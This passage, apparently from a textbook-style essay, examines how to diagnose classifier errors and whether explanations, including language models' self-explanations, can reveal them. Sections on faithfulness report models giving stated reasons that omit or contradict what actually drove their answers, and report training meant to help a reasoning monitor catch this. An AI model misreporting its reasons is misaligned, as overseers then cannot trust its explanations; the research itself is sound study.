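Model A made a specification error. Rewording the prompt had little effect, but adding one sentence about the rule removed nearly all the false alarms. The model still labelled 19 of the 20 player messages toxic, so it hadn't just become more lenient.

Model B detects what the curses are aimed at, but applies the exception only when the prompt doesn't use the word "toxic". It seems to have a fixed concept tied to that word. This is a modelling error when judged against the wording of the prompt, but a specification error if S includes the model's earlier training. Either way, the operator can replace "toxic" with the neutral label.

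Without the rewording test, Model C would have looked just like Model A. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning cut Model C's false alarms from 17 to 6, so the exception accounts for little of the improvement. The model is reacting to incidental wording, which points to a modelling error. The operator should look for a model that gives steadier answers, or at least test several wordings before choosing one.

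Model D often can't name the target, so a clearer rule would help it little. If people can name the target from the same text, this is a modelling error, and the operator needs a more capable model or one trained further on game chat.

The operator should then try the chosen prompt on new messages, since a sentence written to fix these 40 may not work on others. The operator should also test the opposite rule, that all swearing is toxic, which should make Model A label the helicopter message toxic again. If it doesn't, something other than the rule in the prompt is determining the label. The operator can reuse the same messages after adding another rule or whenever the supplier updates the model.

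## What explanations cannot establish

An explanation provides only the first of the three premises in a diagnosis, that the label depended on a certain feature. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that even a better explanation can't show whether the label was wrong if it comes from the model alone and the reader knows nothing about the task.

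### A reader with no knowledge of the task

Chen and colleagues work with three functions. For any text x, f gives the correct label, g gives the model's label, and z marks the model's errors:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

In the terms used here, f(x) is the most probable label under I and g(x) is the most probable label under M. For the helicopter message, f(x) is "not toxic", g(x) is "toxic" and z(x) is 1. Slightly simplified, their causal diagram is:

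correct label — text → model's label ← g → explanation

The plain line doesn't specify whether the text causes the correct label or the reverse. The explanation also depends on the text. No arrow runs from f to the explanation, because methods such as LIME and SHAP only query the model.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The text is new to the model, not part of its training data.
- The model's label is the best guess that g can provide, so nothing else inside g would improve on it.
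- The reader sees the model's label and reasons perfectly, but has no intuitions about the task, such as which words are insulting.

Suppose the same moderation model runs in two games, one that allows swearing at objects and one that forbids all swearing. In both games, the model labels the helicopter message toxic and the explanation highlights "fucking", because the text and g are the same. But the label is wrong in the first game and right in the second, and a reader who knows neither rule cannot tell from the explanation whether the label is right.

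The explanation may still give the reader new information about the model g, since the reader doesn't know everything about it. But nothing in g predicts the correct label f better than the model's own label does, so the reader can do no better than accept that label. The explanation also can't help the reader spot errors. With two labels, anyone who knows the model's label and whether it is wrong (z) also knows the correct label, so better guesses about z would mean better guesses about f, which the explanation can't provide.

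Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. An explanation that highlights "basketball" shows the alien that the model links this string of characters to sport, but not whether basketball is a sport. Knowing the link helps the alien predict the model's other labels, and a second theorem confirms that explanations can improve a person's grasp of g in this way.

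The assumption about the best guess doesn't always hold for language models. Holtzman and colleagues got much better answers from GPT-3 by reading the same probabilities differently. But they needed questions with known answers to show that the new reading was better, and those answers are information about f. Similarly, a model's confidence is a guide to its errors only after somebody has checked it against correct labels. Chen and colleagues recommend adding such information to explanations, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when a certain word is important.

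### What the reader and the data have to supply

Most readers know something about the task. They may know which features are relevant, for instance that race should play no part in predicting whether someone will reoffend. They may also know which way a feature should count, such as that more education shouldn't raise the predicted risk. An explanation is useful because it lets them apply this knowledge.

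People's intuitions about which words are shortcuts can be wrong. Chen and colleagues describe a classifier of fake hotel reviews for which "Chicago" was an important word. Most people would call this a shortcut, and the dataset's fake reviews were all about hotels in Chicago. But naming only the city might be a real sign of a fake, because people who invent a stay also tend to leave out specific details, such as the street or neighbourhood. An explanation would highlight "Chicago" in either case.

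The game's operator can see that the label is wrong without an explanation, because they already know the helicopter message is harmless. The explanation is more useful for working out how the model treats other messages, and so how far the fault extends.

Chen and colleagues leave out S because their question doesn't depend on how g came about, but the same reasoning applies to S. Suppose one developer trains a model on labels that forbid all swearing. Another uses labels that allow swearing at objects but include very few examples of it, and happens to end up with the same g. Any explanation that comes from g alone will be the same for both models, yet on the helicopter message the first model makes a specification error and the second makes a modelling error.

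A consistent pattern across many messages is some evidence about S, since training moves M towards S. The evidence is weak here because a model with few examples of harmless swearing may well learn the simple rule that all swearing is toxic. Influence functions avoid this part of the problem because they use the training examples as well as the model, but they still can't supply I.

### An experiment on predicting incomes

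Chen and colleagues studied how intuitions affect people's use of explanations by asking 242 people recruited online to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw eight profiles with an age, an education level, a prediction and a highlighted feature that supposedly explained the prediction. No real model produced the predictions or explanations, so the researchers could choose every combination.

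For 106 participants, the profiles labelled age and education "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions. These participants agreed with the predictions 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names.

Of those 136, 70 had said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The profiles described either young people with master's degrees or people in their late forties with only a middle school education, so age and education always suggested opposite conclusions about income. The table shows how often these 70 participants agreed with the prediction.

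| Prediction | Education highlighted | Age highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Follows education | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| Follows age | 22.1% | 25.0% |

The predictions in the first row are identical, so the 7-point drop in agreement must come from the explanation. Agreement fell far more, by 59 to 69 points, when the prediction itself went against participants' intuitions, which they could notice without an explanation.

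Chen and colleagues say that these results support their account but don't directly validate the theorem. The theorem compares people who see explanations with people who see only predictions, but every participant in the experiment saw an explanation. The experiment also measured agreement, not whether participants were right.

### Looking for planted faults

The theorem assumes that an explanation reports g correctly. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and checking whether explanations reveal it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did this with image classifiers and explanations that mark the important parts of a picture.

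| Planted fault | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|
| Every bird in front of a sky, every dog in front of a bamboo forest | The background, correctly |
| 10% of the training labels reversed | Much the same areas, whether a picture's label was right or wrong |
| The network's weights replaced with random ones, layer by layer from the top | With several methods, hardly any change |
| Pictures unlike anything in the training data | Often much the same areas as for a model trained on such pictures |

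The backgrounds and the reversed labels are both faults in S, but the explanations revealed only the backgrounds. Explanations that look similar with correct and reversed labels can still be faithful, because a network may depend on the same part of a dog's face whether or not it has learned to label the dog correctly. The explanation shows where the evidence is but doesn't show whether the network draws the right conclusion from it. Influence functions are better for finding reversed labels, as Koh and Liang's work on spam showed.

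The random weights are closer to what Turing called an error of functioning, though their effect resembles a modelling error because M no longer follows S. An explanation that stays the same when the top layers become random can't reflect what the output depended on.

The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling classifiers of dog breeds, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier. The one that relied on backgrounds got median ratings of 2 or 3, depending on the type of explanation. Participants rejected most of the other faulty models more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong, which an expert on dogs can do without any explanation.

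### Faults that nobody expects

These researchers knew where to look, but Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help someone who didn't. In one of their tests, a hospital tag appeared on every X-ray of a prepubescent child's hand, so a model could estimate the age group from the tag. They used similar tags in knee X-rays and dog photos.

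The score measures how closely each explanation matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. The table shows the range of scores across four methods.

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The explanations marked the tag when a model relied on it. But for dog breeds they marked it almost as strongly when the model didn't use it, so a user could easily diagnose a shortcut that wasn't there. All the methods performed poorly when the planted signal was a blurred background instead of a tag.

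Someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at pictures without one. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's explanations of such pictures only weakly resembled a sound model's, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. But a user with only one model couldn't make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and offers more hope that some explanations can detect it.

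In a second study, 200 people rated dog classifiers. Without explanations, their median rating for the faulty model was 4 out of 5. Among people who were not warned about shortcuts, each of three explanation methods lowered the median to 3, which is doubtful but not a rejection. Even among those who were warned, only one method lowered it to 2. That method measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user has to name in advance.

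Both papers are several years old and tested only images. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment by Bastings and colleagues (2021), in which each method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. Some shortcuts in text, such as word overlap between two sentences, are probably as hard to see as a blurred background.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds convincing or resembles the way people reason, but it can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose that removing "fucking" from the helicopter message lowers its probability of being toxic only from 0.83 to 0.80, but removing "kill" lowers it to 0.30. The explanation "the message contains swearing" is then plausible but mostly unfaithful. An operator who believed it would add an exception for swearing, and the message would probably still be classified as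 toxic.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, recommend checking faithfulness first, since developers can do this without involving users. They also point out that two faithful explanations may disagree. LIME and SHAP, for example, are based on different assumptions about what makes a word important, so an operator who gets different words from them can't conclude that one of them has failed.

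The problem is worse for self-explanations, in which language models state their own reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt them. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its label, without access to a record of how it arrived at the label. Asking for an explanation can also change the label, so the explanation may not apply to the label the operator was worried about.

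### Do stated reasons match behaviour?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. They asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation.

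The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test that also includes human observers, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

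Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so its stated principle can't have decided both answers.

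Much of the benefit also has little to do with self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the other four families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. Another model's explanation is therefore roughly 90% as useful as the model's own. The remaining difference suggests that models have some special access to their own workings, but that their explanations convey little of it.

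Results also varied by subject, from an average gain of 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Moderation may be closer to the dilemmas, since it also requires judging conduct. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. For Gemma-3-27B, a perfect observer could have reached a gain of 91.0%, but the gain from the explanations was 34.9%.

Explanations may at least contain clues that a label is wrong. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses simple linear classifiers to extract evidence from texts and finds systematic differences between language models' explanations of correct and incorrect labels. This doesn't contradict the limits theorem, because the linear classifiers provide outside information.

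### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't report their reasons faithfully by default, developers might train them to do so. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested this with multiple-choice questions that came with a line such as "Hint: A". Qwen3-8B had to state how the hint affected its answer. Before training, it predicted a change 8.6% of the time, although about half the answers did change, and its account was completely correct in 8.9% of cases. Training on the measured effects of hints raised that to 83.4%. A Llama model trained the same way to describe Qwen's answers reached 58.1%.

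The trained copy of Qwen describes the original, which does not change. A model that explains itself in the strict sense would change during this training, so its explanations might be out of date. Encouragingly, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that its trained models described their own changed behaviour better than the older behaviour they had learned to describe.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on their written reasoning instead. They added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The training rewarded reasoning that let another model predict what the answer would be without the cue. This discouraged models from omitting a cue's influence from their reasoning, but not from following the cue. After training, a monitor that read the reasoning was about 35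 points better at telling whether a cue had changed the answer.

On more general variations of a question, the improvement was only about 2 points. The training also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one. A model could therefore reliably report when it has followed a hint but still misreport why it called a message toxic. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* recommends checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

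### What readers overlook

Readers may miss a visible flaw in an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations and asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
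|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice, and also the most common in explanations that models produced without interference. An operator may therefore be misled by an unfaithful explanation that looks sound but leaves out the word that mattered.

Participants who agreed with a judgement tended to trust the model (a correlation of 0.82) and were somewhat less likely to report an error. Confident wording such as "clearly" reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but hardly affected trust or agreement. A moderator who already thinks swearing is toxic may therefore read a confident explanation of the helicopter label and see nothing wrong with it.

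The study concerned moral reasoning about pictures, and each person saw only one example. It tested whether people notice flaws that are visible in the explanation itself. They would be even less likely to notice that a coherent, complete explanation is false.

### Explanations as suggestions

The best argument for imperfect explanations is that an operator can use them without knowing whether they are right. If a model's stated reason is that the message contains swearing, the operator can treat this as a guess and test it by changing the message or the instructions. The test is the same whether the guess came from LIME, the model's own account or a player's complaint. The operator risks wasting a test on a false explanation, but may avoid a long search if the explanation is true.

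*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly fail to estimate what they would have decided in a different situation. The remedy is to let the model query itself again without the biasing information, so that an actual decision replaces the estimate.

This defence seems right for many everyday errors, but it depends on somebody proposing the true cause. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study rarely rejected a model for a shortcut they hadn't heard about, and readers often miss what an explanation leaves out. For example, nobody will test whether the model is reacting to message length unless someone suspects it.

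The test may also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can change its answer because of a missing comma, or give different answers to the same prompt. It may also keep its answer after the relevant words are gone, because it relies on what it learned in training. Deleting "fucking" could therefore change the label for a reason unrelated to swearing, or leave it unchanged even though the word mattered. Repeated runs and harmless rewordings help to separate these effects, but they don't fix a text that the deletion has made unnatural.

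Some tests also cover only part of the diagnosis. Changing the words of a message, for example, shows what M depends on but not S. An operator who rents a fixed classifier therefore still has to ask the supplier about the training labels.

Even a successful repair may not show what caused the error. Suppose the operator adds a thousand messages in which players swear at objects, all labelled harmless, and the retrained model now labels the helicopter message correctly. The repair corrected a specification error if the old annotators had marked such messages toxic and the new labels outweighed theirs, or a modelling error if the old labels were right but too few for the model to learn from. The operator has to look up the old labels to find out which. This check is worthwhile because bad labels that remain in the data could still affect similar messages, such as curses at a slow connection.

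Each of these tests also needs someone who can say which label is right. If the game's moderators disagree about the helicopter message, the operator can see that a new prompt changed the label but not whether the change corrected an error.

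## When the intended label is unsettled

A diagnosis compares the model's label with the one the operator would call correct, so it assumes that there is such a label. The operator of the game has decided that the helicopter message is harmless, but people often disagree about other texts, for at least four different reasons:

- An annotator made a mistake. A premise states that an unnamed "they" made little effort to convert local people in Asia, despite the Jesuit presence there, and the hypothesis states that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator marked this pair of sentences as an entailment, and later rejected that label.
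- Annotators legitimately disagree. One reader finds "You're being ridiculous." offensive, another doesn't, and both would give the same answer next week.
- A user's criteria change. A developer who wants no hashtags in a model's output sees that the model has turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and has to decide whether the rule covers that too.
- The text lacks context. "Oh, that's just perfect." could be sincere or sarcastic, and nobody can tell which from the words alone.

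A mistaken label doesn't change the intended process I, because the annotator agrees that the label was wrong. When people legitimately disagree, they have different intended processes, and when one person's criteria change, their I changes over time. When context is missing, a single I may give each label some probability, in which case part of the error is irreducible.

### Telling mistakes from disagreement

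To separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences from MultiNLI. The annotators could give a pair more than one label but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 labels with explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, without the writers' names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

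Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it for that pair later failed to endorse their own explanation. By this standard, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were errors, counting each label once per pair. The annotator who chose "entailment" for the Jesuits pair wrote that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand", which has nothing to do with either sentence. All four annotators rejected this explanation.

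Much of the disagreement remained. The average number of labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha reached 0.69 when the researchers instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, but such a filter is bound to increase agreement. The 15% is probably not typical of other datasets, because the sentence pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement.

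The definition of an error is also debatable. In another pair, the premise is that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives a price in cents. The annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The label counts as an error, though it might be fairer to say the annotator changed their mind. The method also misses any mistake that the annotator who made it never notices.

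Weber-Genzel and colleagues then tested how well automatic methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of each method's top 100 labels were errors, and its average precision, which takes account of the whole ranking.

| Basis for the ranking | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 14.7 | 14.7% |
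| Metadata Archaeology | 18.3 | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5's judgement of the explanations | 21 | 17.6% |
| Datamaps | 23.7 | 22.8% |
| How few of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 35 | 32.5% |
| How few of the four annotators chose the label | 42 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4's judgement of the explanations | 46 | 31.3% |
| The other annotators' judgement of the explanations | 47 | 46.5% |

Datamaps trains a small language model on the labels and treats a label as suspicious if the model gives it a low probability throughout training. Metadata Archaeology uses the same probabilities, but learns what to look for from known errors. Neither did much better than chance at finding errors. A model may give a low probability to an unusual but valid label as well as to a mistake, and around half of these methods' 100 most suspicious labels were valid ones from pairs with several valid labels.

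The comparison isn't quite fair to the training-based methods, which didn't have the explanations that GPT-4 and the annotators had. Ranking labels by how few annotators chose them and using Datamaps to break ties gave the highest average precision of any method, 50.4%. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better.

*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) showed that language models can also do both rounds of the work. Three of the four open models it tested wrote explanations for all three labels on every pair, so a fluent explanation alone is weak evidence that a label is valid. The models then scored their own explanations, and discarding the low-scoring ones generally brought the remaining labels closer to the choices of 100 crowdworkers.

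Removing the errors that the models found also improved a classifier more than removing those that people found. But Zuo and colleagues measured improvement by how well the classifier matched the spread of human labels, so this result doesn't show that the models were better at recognising mistakes.

### One intended process or several?

Suppose five of the game's moderators read the full record of a match, and three call the helicopter message toxic. The operator could set I(toxic|x) to 0.6. The earlier 0.2 reflected missing information, but more context won't change the 0.6 if the moderators already know what happened and disagree about the rule.

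Three moderators would then call the model's "toxic" correct and two would call it an error. Before diagnosing anything, the operator has to choose whose judgement counts as I, which could be one person's or the majority's. The operator could also keep the 0.6 as a target for the model's probability, but would still need a rule for when to take away a player's chat.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the VariErr labels and found that the link between ambiguity and error depends on how error is defined. When an error was a departure from the consensus, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous sentence pairs as for others. When an error was a label that its own annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous pairs. Annotators therefore still stood by many of the labels that departed from the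 consensus. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to decide which pairs were ambiguous.

They also tested whether the annotators seemed to be aiming at one shared truth by measuring how much the acceptance of an explanation varied with the sentence pair, its writer, its judge, and the combination of the two people. Most of the variation should come from some sentence pairs being harder than others if everyone shares one truth, but from the writers and from which writers and judges think alike if people have their own truths.

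Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit better, but their numbers seem more mixed. The variance was 0.94 for sentence pairs, but only 0.02 for writers and 0.23 for combinations of writer and judge. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, but a strict judge and a lenient one may still have the same idea of the right answer. The study also had only four annotators. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training.

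Treating all disagreement between annotators as error can mislead developers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference datasets of the kind used in RLHF. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were purely annotation errors. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* (2024) reports a simulation in which scoring a model against a single correct label per item underestimated its true performance, because some items had more than one correct answer.

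It would be useful to know how much of a model's error comes from the task itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to estimate this by giving two graduate students the same instructions as the model. If the students' error rate is h and the model's is m, the part of the model's error they attribute to the task is:

task part = m × h/(h + m)

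Xu and colleagues apply this separately to near misses and to larger errors. On four education tasks, GPT-5 made fewer errors than GPT-3.5, but the task part changed by less than one percentage point. They take this result as support for their method.

However, the formula almost guarantees such a result. If h is 0.1 and m falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the task part falls only from 0.08 to 0.075, while the rest falls from 0.32 to 0.225, whatever caused the improvement. The method also treats the existing labels as correct, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

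### Criteria that change during grading

Giving one person the final say doesn't always settle I, because people may not know what they want until they see some output. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this when they asked nine developers to assess a language model's work. The model had to list up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags. The developers graded its answers as good or bad, and chose criteria that a tool turned into automatic checks.

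Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept lists in which most entries were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this change in standards "criteria drift". One developer twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades.

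The rule about hashtags also had two meanings. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted Nike left out of the list, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The tool gave both developers the same check, which only looked for the "#" character. The check's results matched the grades of the developer who wanted the name, but not those of the one who wanted it left out.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to whatever the model produced. They compare this to courts, which never finish refining their standards because new cases keep arriving. Their study is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion, because the developers had at most 40 minutes and most worked on a task the researchers supplied. Some may have been learning what the task involved.

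Criteria drift can make errors disappear without any change to the model. A developer who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" turns some wrong answers into right ones. The original rule may have been too strict, or the developer may just have become used to the model's faults.

Settling the intended label can also create errors after the fact. Suppose the game's operator had never thought about swearing at objects before seeing the helicopter message. The prompt can't have misstated a decision nobody had made. Once the operator decides such messages are harmless, the prompt needs a new rule, and somebody should check the older labels against it. Keeping dated versions of the criteria would help separate labels that were wrong from the start from labels that followed an earlier version.

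### When the model's label is better

Even when the criteria are fixed, a model may apply them better than people do. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), Gathani, Zeng and colleagues had language models sort 405 business questions into 11 types, such as questions about the effect of a specific change or about a range of values. They reviewed all 119 cases in which a model and the human coders disagreed.

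The models were wrong in 102 of the 119 cases, typically because they read too much into the wording or confused questions about all the data with questions about part of it. In the other 17, the model's label was better. For example, a model correctly recognised a question about a continuous range that the coders had put in the wrong category. An ordinary evaluation would have counted all 119 as model errors, and would make a similar mistake with the web pages that people had mislabelled.

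The audit had no category for questions with two defensible labels, although there were probably some. Two coders independently described the intent behind each of the 405 questions and at first disagreed on 179. Gathani and colleagues attributed this to real ambiguity. For instance, "How does attrition probability vary for customers with 1 vs. 3 products?" could be a request for a comparison of existing customers, or for a prediction of what would happen if customers changed how many products they had. The coders described six aspects of each question, not only its type, so the 179 can't be compared directly with the 119. Still, some of the 102 "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

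Reviewing only disagreements also misses any mistakes that the models and the coders shared. The audit shows whose label was better, but not why the models went wrong in the 102 cases. To find out, someone would have to compare those labels with the definitions and examples in the prompt, and test whether a clearer prompt removed the errors.

### Errors by the model and problems with the task

Rastogi argues in *What Comes After Auditing* (2023) that anyone repairing a generative model should separate algorithmic errors from problems with the task specification. Audits reveal harmful or inappropriate behaviour, but the proposed repairs often overlook how subjective the task is.

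In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), an earlier user study that Rastogi worked on, participants searched for failures in a sentiment classifier, and several were confused when they couldn't tell a test sentence's sentiment. "I cried all the way home from the cinema", for instance, might be praise or a complaint. If a participant reports the model's answer to such a sentence as a failure and the developers train the model on the opposite label, they have made a decision about the task while believing they were fixing the model.

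Rastogi's distinction is close to the one between modelling errors and specification errors, but a task specification can have a more basic problem than a specification error. A specification error requires an I that S fails to match. If nobody has decided how to label a sentence about crying, there is no I for S to match, and somebody has to decide before anyone can repair the model.

### When the examples fit several rules

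A specification can also leave a label undetermined when the user knows exactly what they want. Suppose the operator has a firm rule that swearing is toxic only if it is aimed at a player. The annotators apply the rule correctly to every training message, but none of the messages contains swearing at an object.

| Message | Annotators' label | Rule: all swearing is toxic | Rule: only swearing at players is toxic |
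|---|---|---|---|
| "fuck you, noob" | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| "you are fucking useless" | toxic | toxic | toxic |
| "nice shot" | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| "their tower is down" | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| "kill the fucking helicopter" | not in the training set | toxic | harmless |

Both rules fit all four training messages. Ten thousand more messages of the same kinds wouldn't help to choose between them.

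The choice can then depend on chance. Let a be 1 if a message contains swearing, and b be 1 if it contains swearing at a player. Otherwise each is 0. A simple classifier computes the score

w₀ + w₁a + w₂b

and turns it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). In the training messages, a and b are always equal, so only the sum of w₁ and w₂ affects the penalty. Suppose training ends with w₀ at −3 and the sum at 6. The toxic training messages get a probability of 0.95 and the harmless ones 0.05, however the 6 is divided between w₁ and w₂.

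The helicopter message has a = 1 and b = 0, so its score is w₁ − 3. Its probability of being toxic is 0.95 if w₁ is 6, and 0.05 if w₁ is 0. Since a and b are equal in every training message, each step of ordinary training changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If w₁ starts 0.3 above w₂, it ends at 3.15 and the helicopter message gets a probability of 0.54. If w₁ starts 0.3 below w₂, it ends at 2.85 and the probability is 0.46, so these two runs would give the message different labels despite using the same data.

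D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar behaviour in large networks. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. In one experiment, they started with five versions of BERT that differed only in random seed, a number that controls the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They then trained each one 20 times on MultiNLI, again changing only the seed.

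All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test set. Their accuracy varied much more on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, and on most of the other specially designed tests. Standard accuracy and HANS accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.07, so picking the model with the best standard score would hardly have helped to avoid the shortcut. Scores on most of the special tests were also only weakly correlated with one another, so a model that passed one could easily fail another.

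D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified training from cases in which the training data rewards a shortcut. A newsgroup classifier that ignored the word "Posting" would have done worse on held-out messages, so any well-trained model should use it. When training is underspecified, some models rely on a shortcut and others avoid it without losing accuracy.

This complicates the earlier diagnosis of BERT's mistakes on HANS as specification errors. MultiNLI links shared words to entailment, which can explain why models trained on it tend to use the shortcut, but not why some use it more than others, since they all had the same training data.

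### Is underspecification a third kind of error?

A wrong label on the helicopter message could then seem to be neither a modelling error nor a specification error, because the annotators made no mistakes and the model fits their labels as well as any model could.

But S is a process, and the training set is only a sample from it. The annotators knew the operator's rule, so they would have labelled the helicopter message harmless if they had seen it. S therefore agrees with I and M doesn't, so the wrong label is a modelling error. The operator could confirm this by asking the annotators to label the message now. On this view, a lack of examples makes an error harder to diagnose from the training data but doesn't change which kind of error it is.

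This argument works only if there is a fact about what the annotators would have done. Perhaps their written rule didn't mention objects, and the label would have depended on who was working that day. Or perhaps the training messages came from a source that could never contain swearing at objects. S(y|x) is the probability of the text and label together, divided by the probability of the text, so it is undefined if the text can't occur. In either case, S doesn't provide the label that both definitions of error require.

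Including the choice of training texts in S doesn't solve the problem either. The hospital records of the few children supported a wrong prediction, so that error had a clear source in the data. But the four training messages in the table don't support one rule over the other.

A separate category would have some practical value, because underspecification needs a different fix. The developers need examples on which the rules disagree, or some other way to build the right rule into the model. More messages of the same kinds won't help, and there are no bad labels to correct. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that requiring a model to follow the right rule need not reduce its accuracy on ordinary test data.

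One test for this category is to retrain the model with several random seeds. If the label changes from run to run, the data probably don't determine it. If the label stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because models of the same design may all learn the simpler rule.

People could end up calling any error underspecified when nobody has investigated it. Every finite set of examples fits many rules, so a broad enough definition would cover every modelling error that more data could fix. It seems best to call an error underspecified only when S gives no label for the text, and otherwise to call it a modelling error or a specification error. Anyone who calls an error underspecified should also name the rules that S leaves open, so that the user can choose between them. In the helicopter case, the operator has already chosen, and a few labelled messages in which players swear at objects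 would give the model evidence for the right rule.
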